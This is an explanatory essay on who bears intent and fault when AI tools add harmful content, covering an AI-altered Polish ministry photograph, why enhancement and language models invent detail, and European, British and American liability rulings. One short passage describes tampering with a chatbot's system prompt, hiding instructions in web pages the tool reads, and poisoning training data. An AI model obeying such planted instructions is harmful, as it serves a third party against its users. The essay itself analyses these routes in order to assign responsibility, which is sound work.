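# Who Is Held to Have Meant It: Intent and Fault When an AI Tool Adds Harmful Content

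## How a harmful element gets into content made with an AI tool

When a text or image made with an AI tool does harm, courts, editors and ordinary readers have to decide who is responsible. The harmful element may be a false accusation, an altered slogan or a sexualised body, and often everyone involved denies having wanted it. Those judging the case must then attribute the act, and the state of mind behind it, to a particular person or firm, or conclude that nobody meant it. Newspapers have their own rules for this, and legal rules vary. Some apply regardless of what anyone was thinking, others depend on how careful people were or what they knew, and most serious crimes require intent.

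One such dispute began with a photograph in Poland. On Sunday 28 June 2026 the city of Poznań marked the seventieth anniversary of the workers' protest of June 1956, which the communist authorities put down by force. At least 58 people died, according to Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, as cited in Do Rzeczy's *Przerobione zdjęcie Sobkowiak-Czarneckiej. MON przeprasza za kompromitującą wpadkę* (2026). Magdalena Sobkowiak-Czarnecka, who had been a deputy defence minister for less than three weeks, attended the morning ceremony at the factory gate where the strike had begun. That evening she posted a picture of it on X. In the original photograph, a man standing to one side wears a black T-shirt that reads "Narodowcy RP", roughly "Nationalists of the Republic of Poland", but the lettering was smeared in the version she posted.

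On Monday Mateusz Kurzejewski, deputy spokesman of the opposition Law and Justice party, posted the original photo online and asked Sobkowiak-Czarnecka why she had used AI to remove the slogan. The ministry answered the same day, according to Trela's *Zdjęcie z Poznania wywołało burzę. Internauci wypatrzyli, co zrobił MON* (2026). Karolina Wasilewska, its head of communications, wrote that her staff had run the picture through AI tools to improve its quality before passing it to the minister, and that this had unintentionally changed parts of it. She apologised, insisted that the ministry had wanted only a technically better picture, and published the organisers' original. WP Tech's *MON opublikowało zdjęcie. Teraz wystosowało przeprosiny* (2026) reports that by Monday evening Sobkowiak-Czarnecka had thanked Kurzejewski for pointing the matter out, said it had been explained, and invited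 the man in the T-shirt to coffee at the ministry.

Few of her critics accepted this. Kurzejewski also asked whether Wasilewska had been overzealous or the minister had made her wishes known, a question reproduced in Niezalezna.pl's *″Kiedy Stalin wycinał Jeżowa ze zdjęcia...″. Internauci bezlitośni po kuriozalnym tłumaczeniu MON*. The MP Paweł Szrot remarked that Stalin did not need to invent such nonsense when he had his police chief Yezhov cut out of a photograph. Mikołaj Bujak, the Polish president's official photographer, acknowledged that AI can speed up technical work but wrote that it "should not change reality", in Kyiv Post's translation.

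The tool altered more than the slogan, contrary to one commenter's claim that it had changed only the one inconvenient element. Niezalezna.pl's *Znikający ″narodowcy″ i zmieniona twarz. Internauci zdemaskowali manipulację nowej wiceminister obrony*, a hostile report, lists changes to the minister's face, the faces of several people near her and the rank insignia of the officer beside her. It also points out that the original was already online, on the site of a military magazine and on the provincial government's page, so anyone who wanted the slogan gone was likely to be caught. wPolityce.pl's *Sobkowiak-Czarnecka ocenzurowała narodowca?* comes from the same political camp and mocks the ministry, but it judges the ministry's explanation probably true because the faces had changed so much. The other changes are decent evidence that nobody aimed an edit at the T-shirt, though someone could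 still have noticed the missing slogan and let it stand.

### The links of the chain

The photograph passed through a human-AI pipeline, the chain of people, firms and AI tools that handle a piece of content before it reaches the public. The four kinds of link in such a chain differ a good deal in what they control and can see.

The developer builds the model. It selects the training data and decides what to test and which requests the model should refuse. It can know how often the model garbles lettering across thousands of test pictures, but it will normally never see the picture that causes the trouble. The deployer offers the tool to others or builds it into a service. It chooses the button's label, such as "enhance", writes any standing instructions, and decides whether the screen shows the user what has changed. It may also hold a log of the user's requests, which is often the best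 evidence of what the user wanted.

The user gives the tool its instructions or material. Users know what they asked for and usually have the original, so they can check the output against both, though they cannot see why the tool produced it. The publisher puts the result before an audience and has the last chance to stop it, but often has only the finished version to judge by.

One party can fill several of these roles. xAI builds and runs the chatbot Grok and publishes its replies on X, the social network xAI owns. In Poznań, different people filled the roles. By the ministry's account, its communications staff used the tool and the deputy minister published the picture, which the tool had already altered when she received it. She may never have seen the original, but she had been at the scene, and her own face was among those changed.

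People who see only the finished content have the least evidence of how a harmful element got into it. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (March 2026) described two pictures that carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave in images. One was a sharpened photograph of a US pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait, in which he had four fingers on each hand. The other showed a fire near the airport at Erbil in Iraq as far larger than it was in the original. The watermark established that a Google tool had a part in both pictures, but not what anyone had typed, because a request to sharpen a picture leaves the same mark as a request for a bigger fire.

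### Five ways in

An unrequested alteration is a change that the tool makes without being asked. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, somebody enhanced a grainy frame from a genuine video of the shooting, and the result went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but AFP reports that some people who saw the enhanced picture took the phone for a weapon. Tools that edit on command also make unrequested changes. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editing model that followed an instruction but also beautified a person in one picture and shifted an elephant in another.

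Fabrication, often called hallucination, occurs when a tool presents a false statement, quotation or source as real. It can happen even when the tool has no original material to alter. Lawyers in several countries have filed briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented.

Sometimes the harmful element is already in the material when the publisher buys it. In 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer supplement from the syndicate King Features whose reading list recommended books that do not exist. A publisher may not know that AI was used in the material it buys.

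The simplest route is the user's own request, but people who later share the result can add a falsehood of their own. In October 2026 the activist Bart Staszewski generated an image of the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, manhandling a woman after a night-time visit to the Constitutional Tribunal. Staszewski said that the image was AI-made. *Fejk z AI zamiast zdjęcia* (2026), published by NCZAS.INFO, a right-wing outlet critical of the governing coalition, reports that government supporters kept sharing it as a photograph, including the deputy minister in charge of the state's centre against disinformation. If that account is right, the false claim came from them and not from Staszewski.

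Finally, someone may tamper with the tool. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user's first message. Outsiders can get a similar effect by hiding instructions in a web page that the tool will read, or by planting material in its training data. A user who then asks an innocent question gets a harmful answer that a third party designed.

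These routes matter for attribution because they differ in where the human decision lies. Tampering and a deliberate request each involve somebody who wanted a particular output. With an unrequested alteration or a fabrication, there may be no such person, so those assigning fault look to people who could have foreseen or caught the error.

### Why the tools invent detail

When an AI tool enhances a small or blurred picture, it has to supply detail that is missing from the file. To most people, "enhance" suggests that the tool only reveals detail that is already there.

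Turning a small picture into a larger, sharper one is called super-resolution. In the tests that Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) ran for *VHA*, each picture went in at 128 by 128 pixels and came out at 512 by 512, sixteen times as many. Many different sharp pictures would shrink to the same small one, so the right one cannot be worked out from the small one alone. A generative tool fills in the missing detail from its training, producing the sort of face, brickwork or fabric that usually goes with a blur of that kind. The guess is often good, but a bad guess also looks sharp, so the viewer has no cue that it is wrong. Engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. In *Hallucination Score* (2025), Ren and colleagues offer a way to measure and reduce such errors, but they concede that restoring all the missing detail is infeasible and that plausible but invented details may remain.

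Small errors matter more in lettering than in foliage, because one wrong letter can make a different word or no word at all. *TGSR* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces garbled text in enhanced pictures to two causes. Either the input holds too little evidence and the model's learned patterns override it, or the text is of a kind that rarely appeared in the training data, such as an unusual font or an unfamiliar language. Both causes could apply to small Polish lettering on a shirt in the background, but this is a guess about the ministry's picture, since its statement named no tool.

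The same work shows that developers can reduce such errors. Hu and colleagues ran pictures through four enhancement models, compared more than three million snippets of text with the true wording, and trained a detector to spot text likely to come out wrong. Where the detector flags text, their system moves that patch closer to a plain enlargement and leaves it blurry. This raised the precision of the readable text by up to 17.68 percentage points without making the pictures look worse.

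A developer that relies on the usual quality scores may still miss the defect. Ryou and colleagues asked 200 people to rate 540 enhanced pictures for invented, lost or altered content, with the true picture alongside, and then checked how well the standard automatic measures agreed with those ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best of the usual measures of image quality and similarity reached 0.28, and one popular measure came out at about zero. In one example, the version in which a building had become a rock formation scored better on a standard measure. Their own measure, designed for this purpose, reached 0.66.

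Text generators invent things in a similar way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing on the continuations that its training has made likely. Nothing in that step checks whether the sentence is true. When the training data repeat a fact thousands of times, the likely continuation is usually true. When the data contain little about a subject, such as a minor court case or a private person's life, the model can still reproduce the form that writing on such subjects usually takes. A legal citation, for example, consists of two names, a volume, a page and a year, and a model can fill in that pattern as fluently for a case that never happened as for a famous one. Letting the model search the web gives it better evidence, but it still composes the answer in the same way.

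### Grades of fault

The law sorts a person's state of mind into grades. To see how they differ, suppose a woman keeps a heavy flowerpot on the ledge of her fourth-floor balcony, over a busy pavement, and it falls and injures a man below.

A woman who pushes a pot off a ledge in order to hit a man below acts with intent. Suppose she only wants to clear the ledge for the painters, and sweeps everything off it at noon, when the pavement is full. She doesn't want to hurt anyone, but she is practically certain that the pot will hit somebody. She therefore acts with knowledge, which some criminal codes treat as a form of intent and others do not. A person can also know a fact because somebody has told her. If a neighbour rings to say that the pot is hanging over the edge, she has what lawyers call notice, and can no longer plead ignorance.

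Recklessness is the conscious taking of an unjustified risk. A woman is reckless if she sees a pot rocking in the wind, realizes that it may fall, and goes back to her film. She is negligent if the risk never occurs to her because she has not looked at the bracket, which has been cracked for a year, when a reasonable person would have. Not having thought of the risk is an answer to a charge of recklessness but not to one of negligence, which depends on whether her conduct met a standard of care, whatever she was thinking.

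If the rule for falling objects is strict liability, the owner of a pot that falls from its bracket has to pay, even if the bracket was new and a builder had checked it that morning. Roman law had a rule of this sort, which made the occupier of a dwelling liable for whatever anyone threw or poured from it into the street.

The same scale applies to the Polish T-shirt. A user who tells the tool to remove the slogan acts intentionally, and one who sees the smear and passes the picture on anyway acts knowingly. Someone who is aware that these tools mangle lettering and chooses not to look is reckless, and someone who never thinks to compare the two versions may be negligent. In its statement, the ministry denied intent but did not address knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Its account is consistent with negligence, because the communications staff had the original and could have compared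 it with the new version before sending anything to the minister.

Kurzejewski's second question, about the head of communications and the minister, raised the other half of the problem, which is whose state of mind counts, if anyone's does. He named two people, but either the firm that built the tool or the firm that offered it to the ministry as a way to improve photographs may have known far more about garbled lettering than anyone in Warsaw did. Each of these people and firms can have a different state of mind, and it may be that none of them both foresaw the change and wanted it.

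## Strict liability: answering for content without proof of fault

If nobody in the chain foresaw and wanted a harmful change, a rule that requires a guilty mind leaves the injured person with no one to hold responsible. Under strict liability, even an honest explanation of how the harm happened does not excuse the defendant. English newspapers were subject to a rule of this kind for much of the twentieth century, and several German courts now apply a version of it to chatbots and AI search.

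### The churchwarden who did not exist

In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, a Manchester newspaper, ran a light-hearted article about a motor festival in Dieppe. It described Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham, in the company of a woman who was not his wife. The paper said its correspondent had invented him. But a real barrister was named Thomas Artemus Jones, and although he was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, several of his friends testified that they had thought the article was about him. A jury awarded him £1,750. The House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910), where the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loreburn, said that a publisher could not escape liability by showing that he had "intended in his breast not to defame".

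Under that rule a claimant had to prove that the words would lower him in the eyes of ordinary people, that reasonable readers would take them to refer to him, and that the defendant had published them to at least one other person. The court presumed the words were false and had done damage. It did not matter what the writer meant, whether he had ever heard of the claimant, or how carefully the editor had checked. A publisher could still win by proving the statement true, showing that it was honest comment on a matter of public interest, or relying on privilege, which protects publications such as fair reports of trials. Newsagents and lending libraries had a further defence if they neither knew nor ought to have known that they were handling a libel.

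A language model that fills a gap with a likely-sounding name does much the same as the Dieppe correspondent, so the rule in *Hulton* would seem to fit fabrication well. But it is unclear whether the firm running the model has published anything. In 2009 Mr Justice Eady, in the English High Court, held that Google was not the publisher of a search snippet that put a distance-learning company next to the word "scam". Software had assembled the snippet, and nobody at Google had helped choose the words. Unlike a snippet, which copies words that somebody else wrote, a sentence from a generative model may have no other author.

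American constitutional law has largely ended strict liability for the press. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) requires public officials who sue for libel to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) let private individuals win by proving a lesser degree of fault, but held that states may not hold the press liable without any fault. Most states now require at least negligence. The Court reasoned that some error is inevitable in free debate, and that publishers who must guarantee every fact will print less. Strict liability may survive for false statements about private people on purely private matters, since the Court has never squarely settled that question. Most claimants plead fault anyway, and the radio host Mark Walters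 lost his suit against OpenAI in Georgia in 2025 partly because he could not prove it.

Britain softened the rule by statute. The Defamation Act 1952 created a defence for innocent publishers who offered a correction and an apology, but they had to show that they had taken all reasonable care, and few used it. The Defamation Act 1996 replaced it with a simpler defence. The publisher offers a correction, an apology and compensation, and a claimant who refuses will normally lose unless he can show that the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the words referred to him and were false and defamatory. In 2004 the Court of Appeal read "reason to believe" as something close to recklessness, so a publisher does not lose the defence through ordinary carelessness. The Defamation Act 2013 added a threshold of serious harm and a defence for publishers who reasonably believed that publication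 was in the public interest. A British publisher can therefore still be liable for a libel it never intended, but it pays much less if it admits the mistake promptly. The 1996 defence would suit publishers quite well when an AI tool introduces an honest error.

### Why a German order to stop needs no fault

German law imposes strict liability when the remedy is an order to stop. Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets owners demand that others stop interfering with their property, and courts have long applied it by analogy to reputation. The person who must stop is called the *Störer*, or interferer. LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court's judgment on Google's AI Overviews, restates the doctrine that a *Störer* is anyone who has caused the interference or whose conduct gives reason to fear one, regardless of fault.

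An order to stop doesn't require fault because it concerns the future. If a flowerpot is hanging over a pavement, the people below need the owner to take it down, whether she was careless or a storm shifted it. Compensation for a past injury, by contrast, generally requires intent or negligence under section 823 of the code. The order carries the threat of a fine, but only for disobeying it.

In a reputation case, the claimant has to show that an unlawful statement concerns them and is attributable to the defendant. The claim also requires a risk of repetition, which courts infer from the first occurrence unless the defendant signs an undertaking to pay a penalty if it happens again. Taking the text down usually does not remove that risk. The defendant can still argue that the statement is true, that it is a protected opinion, or that it is somebody else's.

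Most disputes over AI have depended on that last defence, because German law distinguishes two kinds of interferer. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a direct interferer makes the statement or adopts somebody else's as its own, and a court can order it to stop at once. An indirect interferer only helps another person's statement to spread. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, classed ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, so they have to act only after a concrete notice of an obvious violation. The category therefore determines whether a firm is responsible from the moment the text appears or only after somebody has complained.

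### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The Munich case concerned two publishing companies. One has twelve imprints and runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the other is its subsidiary GeraMond, which specialises in technology and history. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 that search produced an AI Overview, a summary written by a generative model and shown above the ordinary results. It began with "yes", mentioned dubious business practices and subscription traps, linked the publishers with outside companies, and ended with advice for customers. A search on 26 January produced a similar text.

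The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the complaint by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still returned a text with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The court heard the case on 23 April and gave judgment on 28 May, although news reports such as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dated the ruling to 12 June.

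The judges treated Google as a direct interferer mainly because the overviews contained statements found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the outside companies or reported that they kept changing names. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, never mentioned the publishers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers' trade association denied any such connection in an affidavit, and that Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

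The court also relied on the form of the text, which extends the ruling beyond fabrications. The overview affirmed the user's question, sorted the material under its own headings and gave recommendations, all in words that no source had used. This reasoning would also cover an overview that faithfully summarised a false web page, and the court applied it that way to some of the complaints. When Google pointed to hostile customer reviews as the basis for several allegations, the judges answered that Google had made those allegations its own by putting them in new words, and that anonymous reviews did not prove them true.

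LG München I next relied on Google's control of the system. It attributed the results to Google because Google introduced the system and offers it to the public, and nobody else can influence its algorithms. This argument concerned the system as a whole. Nobody at Google chose the sentence about Verlagshaus24, and the judges did not suggest otherwise. They thought it enough that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them. An ordinary search engine cannot do the equivalent for the pages it lists, because it has no way of knowing whether they are accurate.

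Search engines are treated leniently because nobody could use the internet without them and a general duty to check would threaten their existence. Google also relied on this reasoning, but the court replied that it does not apply to AI Overviews, because a list of links already makes the mass of data usable and the summary is an added convenience. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they produced nothing to support this.

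Google's remaining defence was that sensible users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper front page. German press law protects people against a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many readers see only the headline. The judges added that an answer users had to verify link by link would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. They noted that the overview carried no warning of unreliability, so they did not have to decide what a prominent one would have done. PPC Land's first report on the case and Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* therefore overstate the judgment when they present it as a ruling that a label or disclaimer is not enough. The judges' reasoning about front pages does suggest that small print would not help much.

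A further passage concerns whether the victims could sue. If Google were merely an indirect interferer, it would have to act only on obvious violations, and most false statements about a company's business practices are not obvious to an outsider. The owners of the linked pages had never made the statements, so the publishers could not sue them either and would have had nobody to sue.

The ruling is less strict than its headlines suggest. The judges considered but did not decide whether the duty to check an overview arises only after someone complains, because the publishers had already complained through two channels. They did refuse to limit that duty to obvious violations. Another court could therefore accept the whole judgment and still decline to hold a firm liable if it corrected a false overview after the first complaint.

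Google must not repeat the prohibited statements. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of members of its management for up to six months, with a two-year limit on total detention. The order is not limited to Germany. Google argued that the system had changed and no longer showed these texts, but it had signed no undertaking, and the court could not rule out that they would return. The publishers lost on two statements. The first, about a supposed link to a debt-collection firm, was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not disproved it. The second appeared in neither overview. Google must pay 80 per cent of the court costs. The decision is interim, and Google told reporters that it would appeal.

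### Hamburg, Hamm, Frankfurt and a dissent from Berlin

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result eight months earlier in a much shorter decision. On 6 August 2025 Grok, replying to a user on X, listed the campaign group Campact among organisations that depended heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any public money. The respondent, which heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies as xAI, had the chance to reply but submitted nothing on the point. LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the statement on 23 September, holding that the account's operator had adopted it by presenting it there. The court considered AI authorship irrelevant because Grok described its own answers as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. The order is a weak precedent because it is interim and nobody argued the other side.

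The Higher Regional Court in Hamm considered a fuller defence from a cosmetic clinic whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr Rick and Dr Nick". On 3 April 2025 the clinic's website chatbot told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked again, it produced two specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man has a specialist qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic under unfair-competition law and has published the judgment of 12 May 2026.

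The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, that no human decision lay behind any one answer, and that its contractor had trained the system only on the clinic's own accurate texts. The judges were prepared to assume most of this but still found against the clinic. They relied on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice decision about contract-drafting software, in which the provider was held responsible for documents that no person had composed. The human decision was the clinic's choice to put the chatbot on its website and set the limits of its work. The clinic had also shown its control over the chatbot by switching it off within days of the complaint, then adding an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

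The Hamm judges went further than the Munich judges on the unreliability of AI. They knew of no general evidence that consumers distrust chatbots, and thought that many trust a computer's answer more because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes. They also held that the clinic would have lost even if the test had been whether it took due care, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications and an invented answer was foreseeable. The judges threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for any *culpable* breach of their order. They left open what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records the case as not final in June 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision with a Canadian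 one from 2024 that also held a company liable for what its chatbot said, though the Canadian tribunal found the company careless.

A copyright case also addressed the user's role. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's official legal database, the operators of a language model are liable for infringing output because they control it. That control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts are not enough. An appeal is pending in Munich. Such a rule would put responsibility on the person who set out to get the harmful content, even where liability does not require fault.

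Truth remains a complete defence in all of these cases. A group of plastic surgeons challenged an AI Overview about penis enlargement under competition law, since Google dominates the search market. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected their application on 10 September 2025 because the summary was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. However, the judges thought it quite possible that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct competitors, which heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes as a new route for companies to challenge false AI texts.

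Vetrugno sees these four decisions as converging, but a Berlin court went the other way four days after the Munich judgment. A company selling branded perfumes complained that AI Overviews and a related chat feature recommended cheap imitations by reference to its trademarks. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application on 1 June. The court reasoned that an attentive user understands that the operator has merely created a new format for search results and is not presenting content of its own. It also reasoned that the operator has no determining influence on the text, which depends on what third parties have published.

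The two results are compatible. The complaint in Berlin was about information that third-party sites really did contain, while in Munich the worst allegations appeared only in the AI output. Trademark law also has its own test, which is whether the defendant uses the sign in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, similarly reads the two rulings as early guidance on when an output will count as the provider's own statement. But the courts disagree about control. The Munich judges looked at who designs and runs the system, while the Berlin judges looked at who determines a particular answer. The operator of a generative model has a great deal of the first kind of control and little of the second. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* concludes that the question is wide open. If the Hamm appeal goes ahead, the Federal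 Court of Justice could settle part of it, but the Hamm case is easier because it concerns a company's chatbot talking about the company itself, not a search engine summarising information about other people.

### Product liability covers bodies and property

Strict liability is more familiar from defective goods. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, extends it to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, however careful the manufacturer was. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or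 the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. In most cases, the manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The directive will do little for most victims of harmful content. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to psychological health), damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, add that pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. They also state that information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files. The Munich publishers could not have used the directive for these reasons.

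The line between software and information will cause disputes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and said to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the printed paper. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would presumably cite that case. The user would reply that the software itself had malfunctioned in producing the advice, and no court has yet decided the point under the new directive. A woman might have a stronger claim if an AI tool sexualised her photograph without being asked and she developed depression diagnosed by a doctor. The directive lists that kind of harm, and an image tool that does this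 unprompted is arguably unsafe.

### Laws against blaming the machine

California has barred by statute the argument that the clinic tried in Hamm. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil suit who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Utah has had a narrower rule since 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection rules cannot argue in its defence that generative AI made the offending statement.

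Neither law creates strict liability. A Californian claimant still has to prove negligence, or whatever else the claim requires, and the statute expressly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It prevents them from naming the software as the responsible party. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the output or that a user deliberately provoked it, because both arguments concern human conduct. The statute probably changes few results, since a program has no money or legal personality and American courts were unlikely to hold one responsible, but it spares claimants an expensive argument about whether the AI acted autonomously.

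### The case for and against

The economist Steven Shavell set out the main argument about incentives in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A negligence rule affects how carefully a firm does something, while strict liability also affects how much of it the firm does. Suppose that an AI search feature gives ten million answers a day, that one in a million falsely accuses somebody, and that each false accusation does €2,000 worth of harm. The daily harm is then €20,000. A checking system that caught half of the errors would prevent €10,000 of harm a day but cost €15,000, so a reasonable firm would not buy it. The firm is therefore not negligent, and under a negligence rule the ten people it falsely accuses each day bear the whole loss. Under strict liability the firm still would not buy the system, but it would pay the €20,000, which would give it a reason to find a cheaper check,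 and to drop the feature if it was not worth that much.

Strict liability can also lead a firm to withdraw a feature that does more good than harm. Suppose, with the same figures, that the feature earns the firm €12,000 a day in advertising and saves its users, who pay nothing, time worth €50,000. The firm must pay for all of the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it will withdraw the feature or stop it from answering questions about named people and companies. American courts feared the same result for newspapers, and German courts for search engines. The Hamm case contains a small example. The clinic employs, or has employed, doctors who really are specialists, and it advertised this on its website, but its new filter suppresses the word altogether, so the chatbot presumably can no longer give patients a true answer either.

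How serious the danger is remains an empirical question, and firms have so far given courts more assertion than evidence. Google did not substantiate its warning in Munich, and its overviews were still appearing after the judgment. But that judgment was an interim order about two companies, and a stream of damages claims under a strict rule might have a very different effect.

The strongest fairness argument for strict liability is the victim's position. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an illustrator who drew a picture for a *Sydney Morning Herald* story about the 1970 disappearance of a three-year-old girl. The paper credited the illustrator, and Google's AI summary then named that person as the alleged murderer. Google corrected it quickly. Nobody had previously made the accusation, so there was no original author to sue, and the newspaper had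 done nothing wrong. If Google's engineers had also been reasonably careful, a negligence rule would leave the illustrator with the loss. A firm that runs the system for profit can spread such losses over its revenue or insure against them, which an illustrator cannot do.

One objection to strict liability is that it is unfair to make a firm pay when it has done everything reasonable. This objection is strong against large awards of damages but much weaker against orders to stop or correct the content, which cost the firm little and which the victim needs regardless of what anyone intended. An operator cannot guarantee compliance with such orders, because a probabilistic system may still produce the prohibited content. German law addresses this by fining only culpable breaches, so a firm whose sensible filter happened to fail would have a defense. On present evidence, the case for liability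 without fault is good for orders and corrections but unproven for compensation.

### Paying and being guilty

A court can impose strict liability without finding that anyone behaved badly. The Lords did not conclude that the *Sunday Chronicle* had set out to smear a barrister, and the Munich judges did not suggest that Google wanted to ruin a publisher of books on technology and history. The Munich judges even counted the lack of human conviction against Google, reasoning that an algorithm's opinion was mainly a commercial product and that Google's interest in expressing it weighed less than a speaker's would. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, likewise want the law to judge the firms behind them by objective standards.

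Newspaper readers may not notice the difference between liability and fault. In Connor's headline, Google is liable for "fake" answers, a word that suggests somebody faked them. German law requires different degrees of fault for different consequences. An order to stop requires no fault, damages usually require at least negligence, and the crime of knowingly spreading a defamatory falsehood requires the speaker to have known that it was false. A firm can therefore be ordered to stop without owing damages or having committed this crime.

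Polish law has a similar first step. Under article 24 of the civil code, a person whose dignity, good name or image has been unlawfully infringed can demand, without proving fault, that the infringer stop and repair the effects, for example with a public statement. It is doubtful whether smearing the slogan on a man's T-shirt was such an infringement. If it had been, the ministry's explanation about image quality would have been irrelevant, and its apology and publication of the original photograph would have been most of what he could demand.

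## Negligence: how much care is owed

Compensation usually depends on fault, unlike an order to take a statement down, and negligence is normally the lowest grade of fault required. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

The Canadian chatbot case of 2024, which DLA Piper compared with the Hamm decision, contains all four parts of a negligence claim. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within ninety days. The airline's real policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after the journey. A tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada owed Moffatt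 a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and had caused him to pay too much. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Air Canada's duty was easy to establish because the airline was dealing with its own customer. A stranger whom an AI tool falsely accuses is in a weaker position. Common-law courts hesitate to impose a general duty of care over words that cause no physical injury, partly because a false sentence can reach any number of people and cause any amount of financial loss. Victims of false text therefore usually sue for defamation. They don't have to establish a duty of care in defamation because the law already protects reputation, and negligence matters only as the level of fault.

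A judge deciding whether a human reporter breached the standard of care can look at what the reporter did before printing a sentence. When a language model generates a sentence, nobody has done anything about that particular sentence beforehand, so the judge has to look at earlier, general decisions, such as how the developer tested the model, what warning the deployer put on the screen, and whether the deployer let the tool answer questions about named people. The user's and publisher's conduct is easier to judge because they had the finished text or picture in front of them.

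Causation also becomes harder to prove. The claimant must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. That is simple if the precaution was having somebody read the text, but if it was better training of the AI tool, the claimant must show that more training would have removed one particular sentence, which may never appear again. A developer can also blame somebody further along the chain, such as an editor who published without checking. Courts tend to reject that excuse when the later person's carelessness was foreseeable, and both may then have to pay.

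A negligence claim requires damage. In a common-law country, the man in the Poznań photograph could not have sued for negligence, however careless the ministry's staff had been, because the smeared slogan caused him no damage.

### Learned Hand's test

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from Learned Hand, an American federal appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours, and could have called for help in time if he had been aboard. Hand wrote that the care required depends on the burden of taking precautions (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss if one happens (L). An owner who fails to take precautions is careless if B is less than P times L.

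Invented figures show how this would work for an AI tool. Suppose a press office enhances its photographs with AI, one picture in 10,000 comes out with a damaging alteration, and each such alteration costs somebody $100,000. The expected loss per picture, P times L, is $10. Having a colleague compare each picture with the original costs $5. Since $5 is less than $10, an office that skips the comparison is careless.

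This assumes that the colleague catches every damaging alteration. If the colleague catches only 40 per cent of them, the check prevents $4 of expected loss and costs $5, so a reasonable office could do without it. The proper comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the loss it would prevent, which is why the search firm in the earlier example was not negligent when it turned down the checking system.

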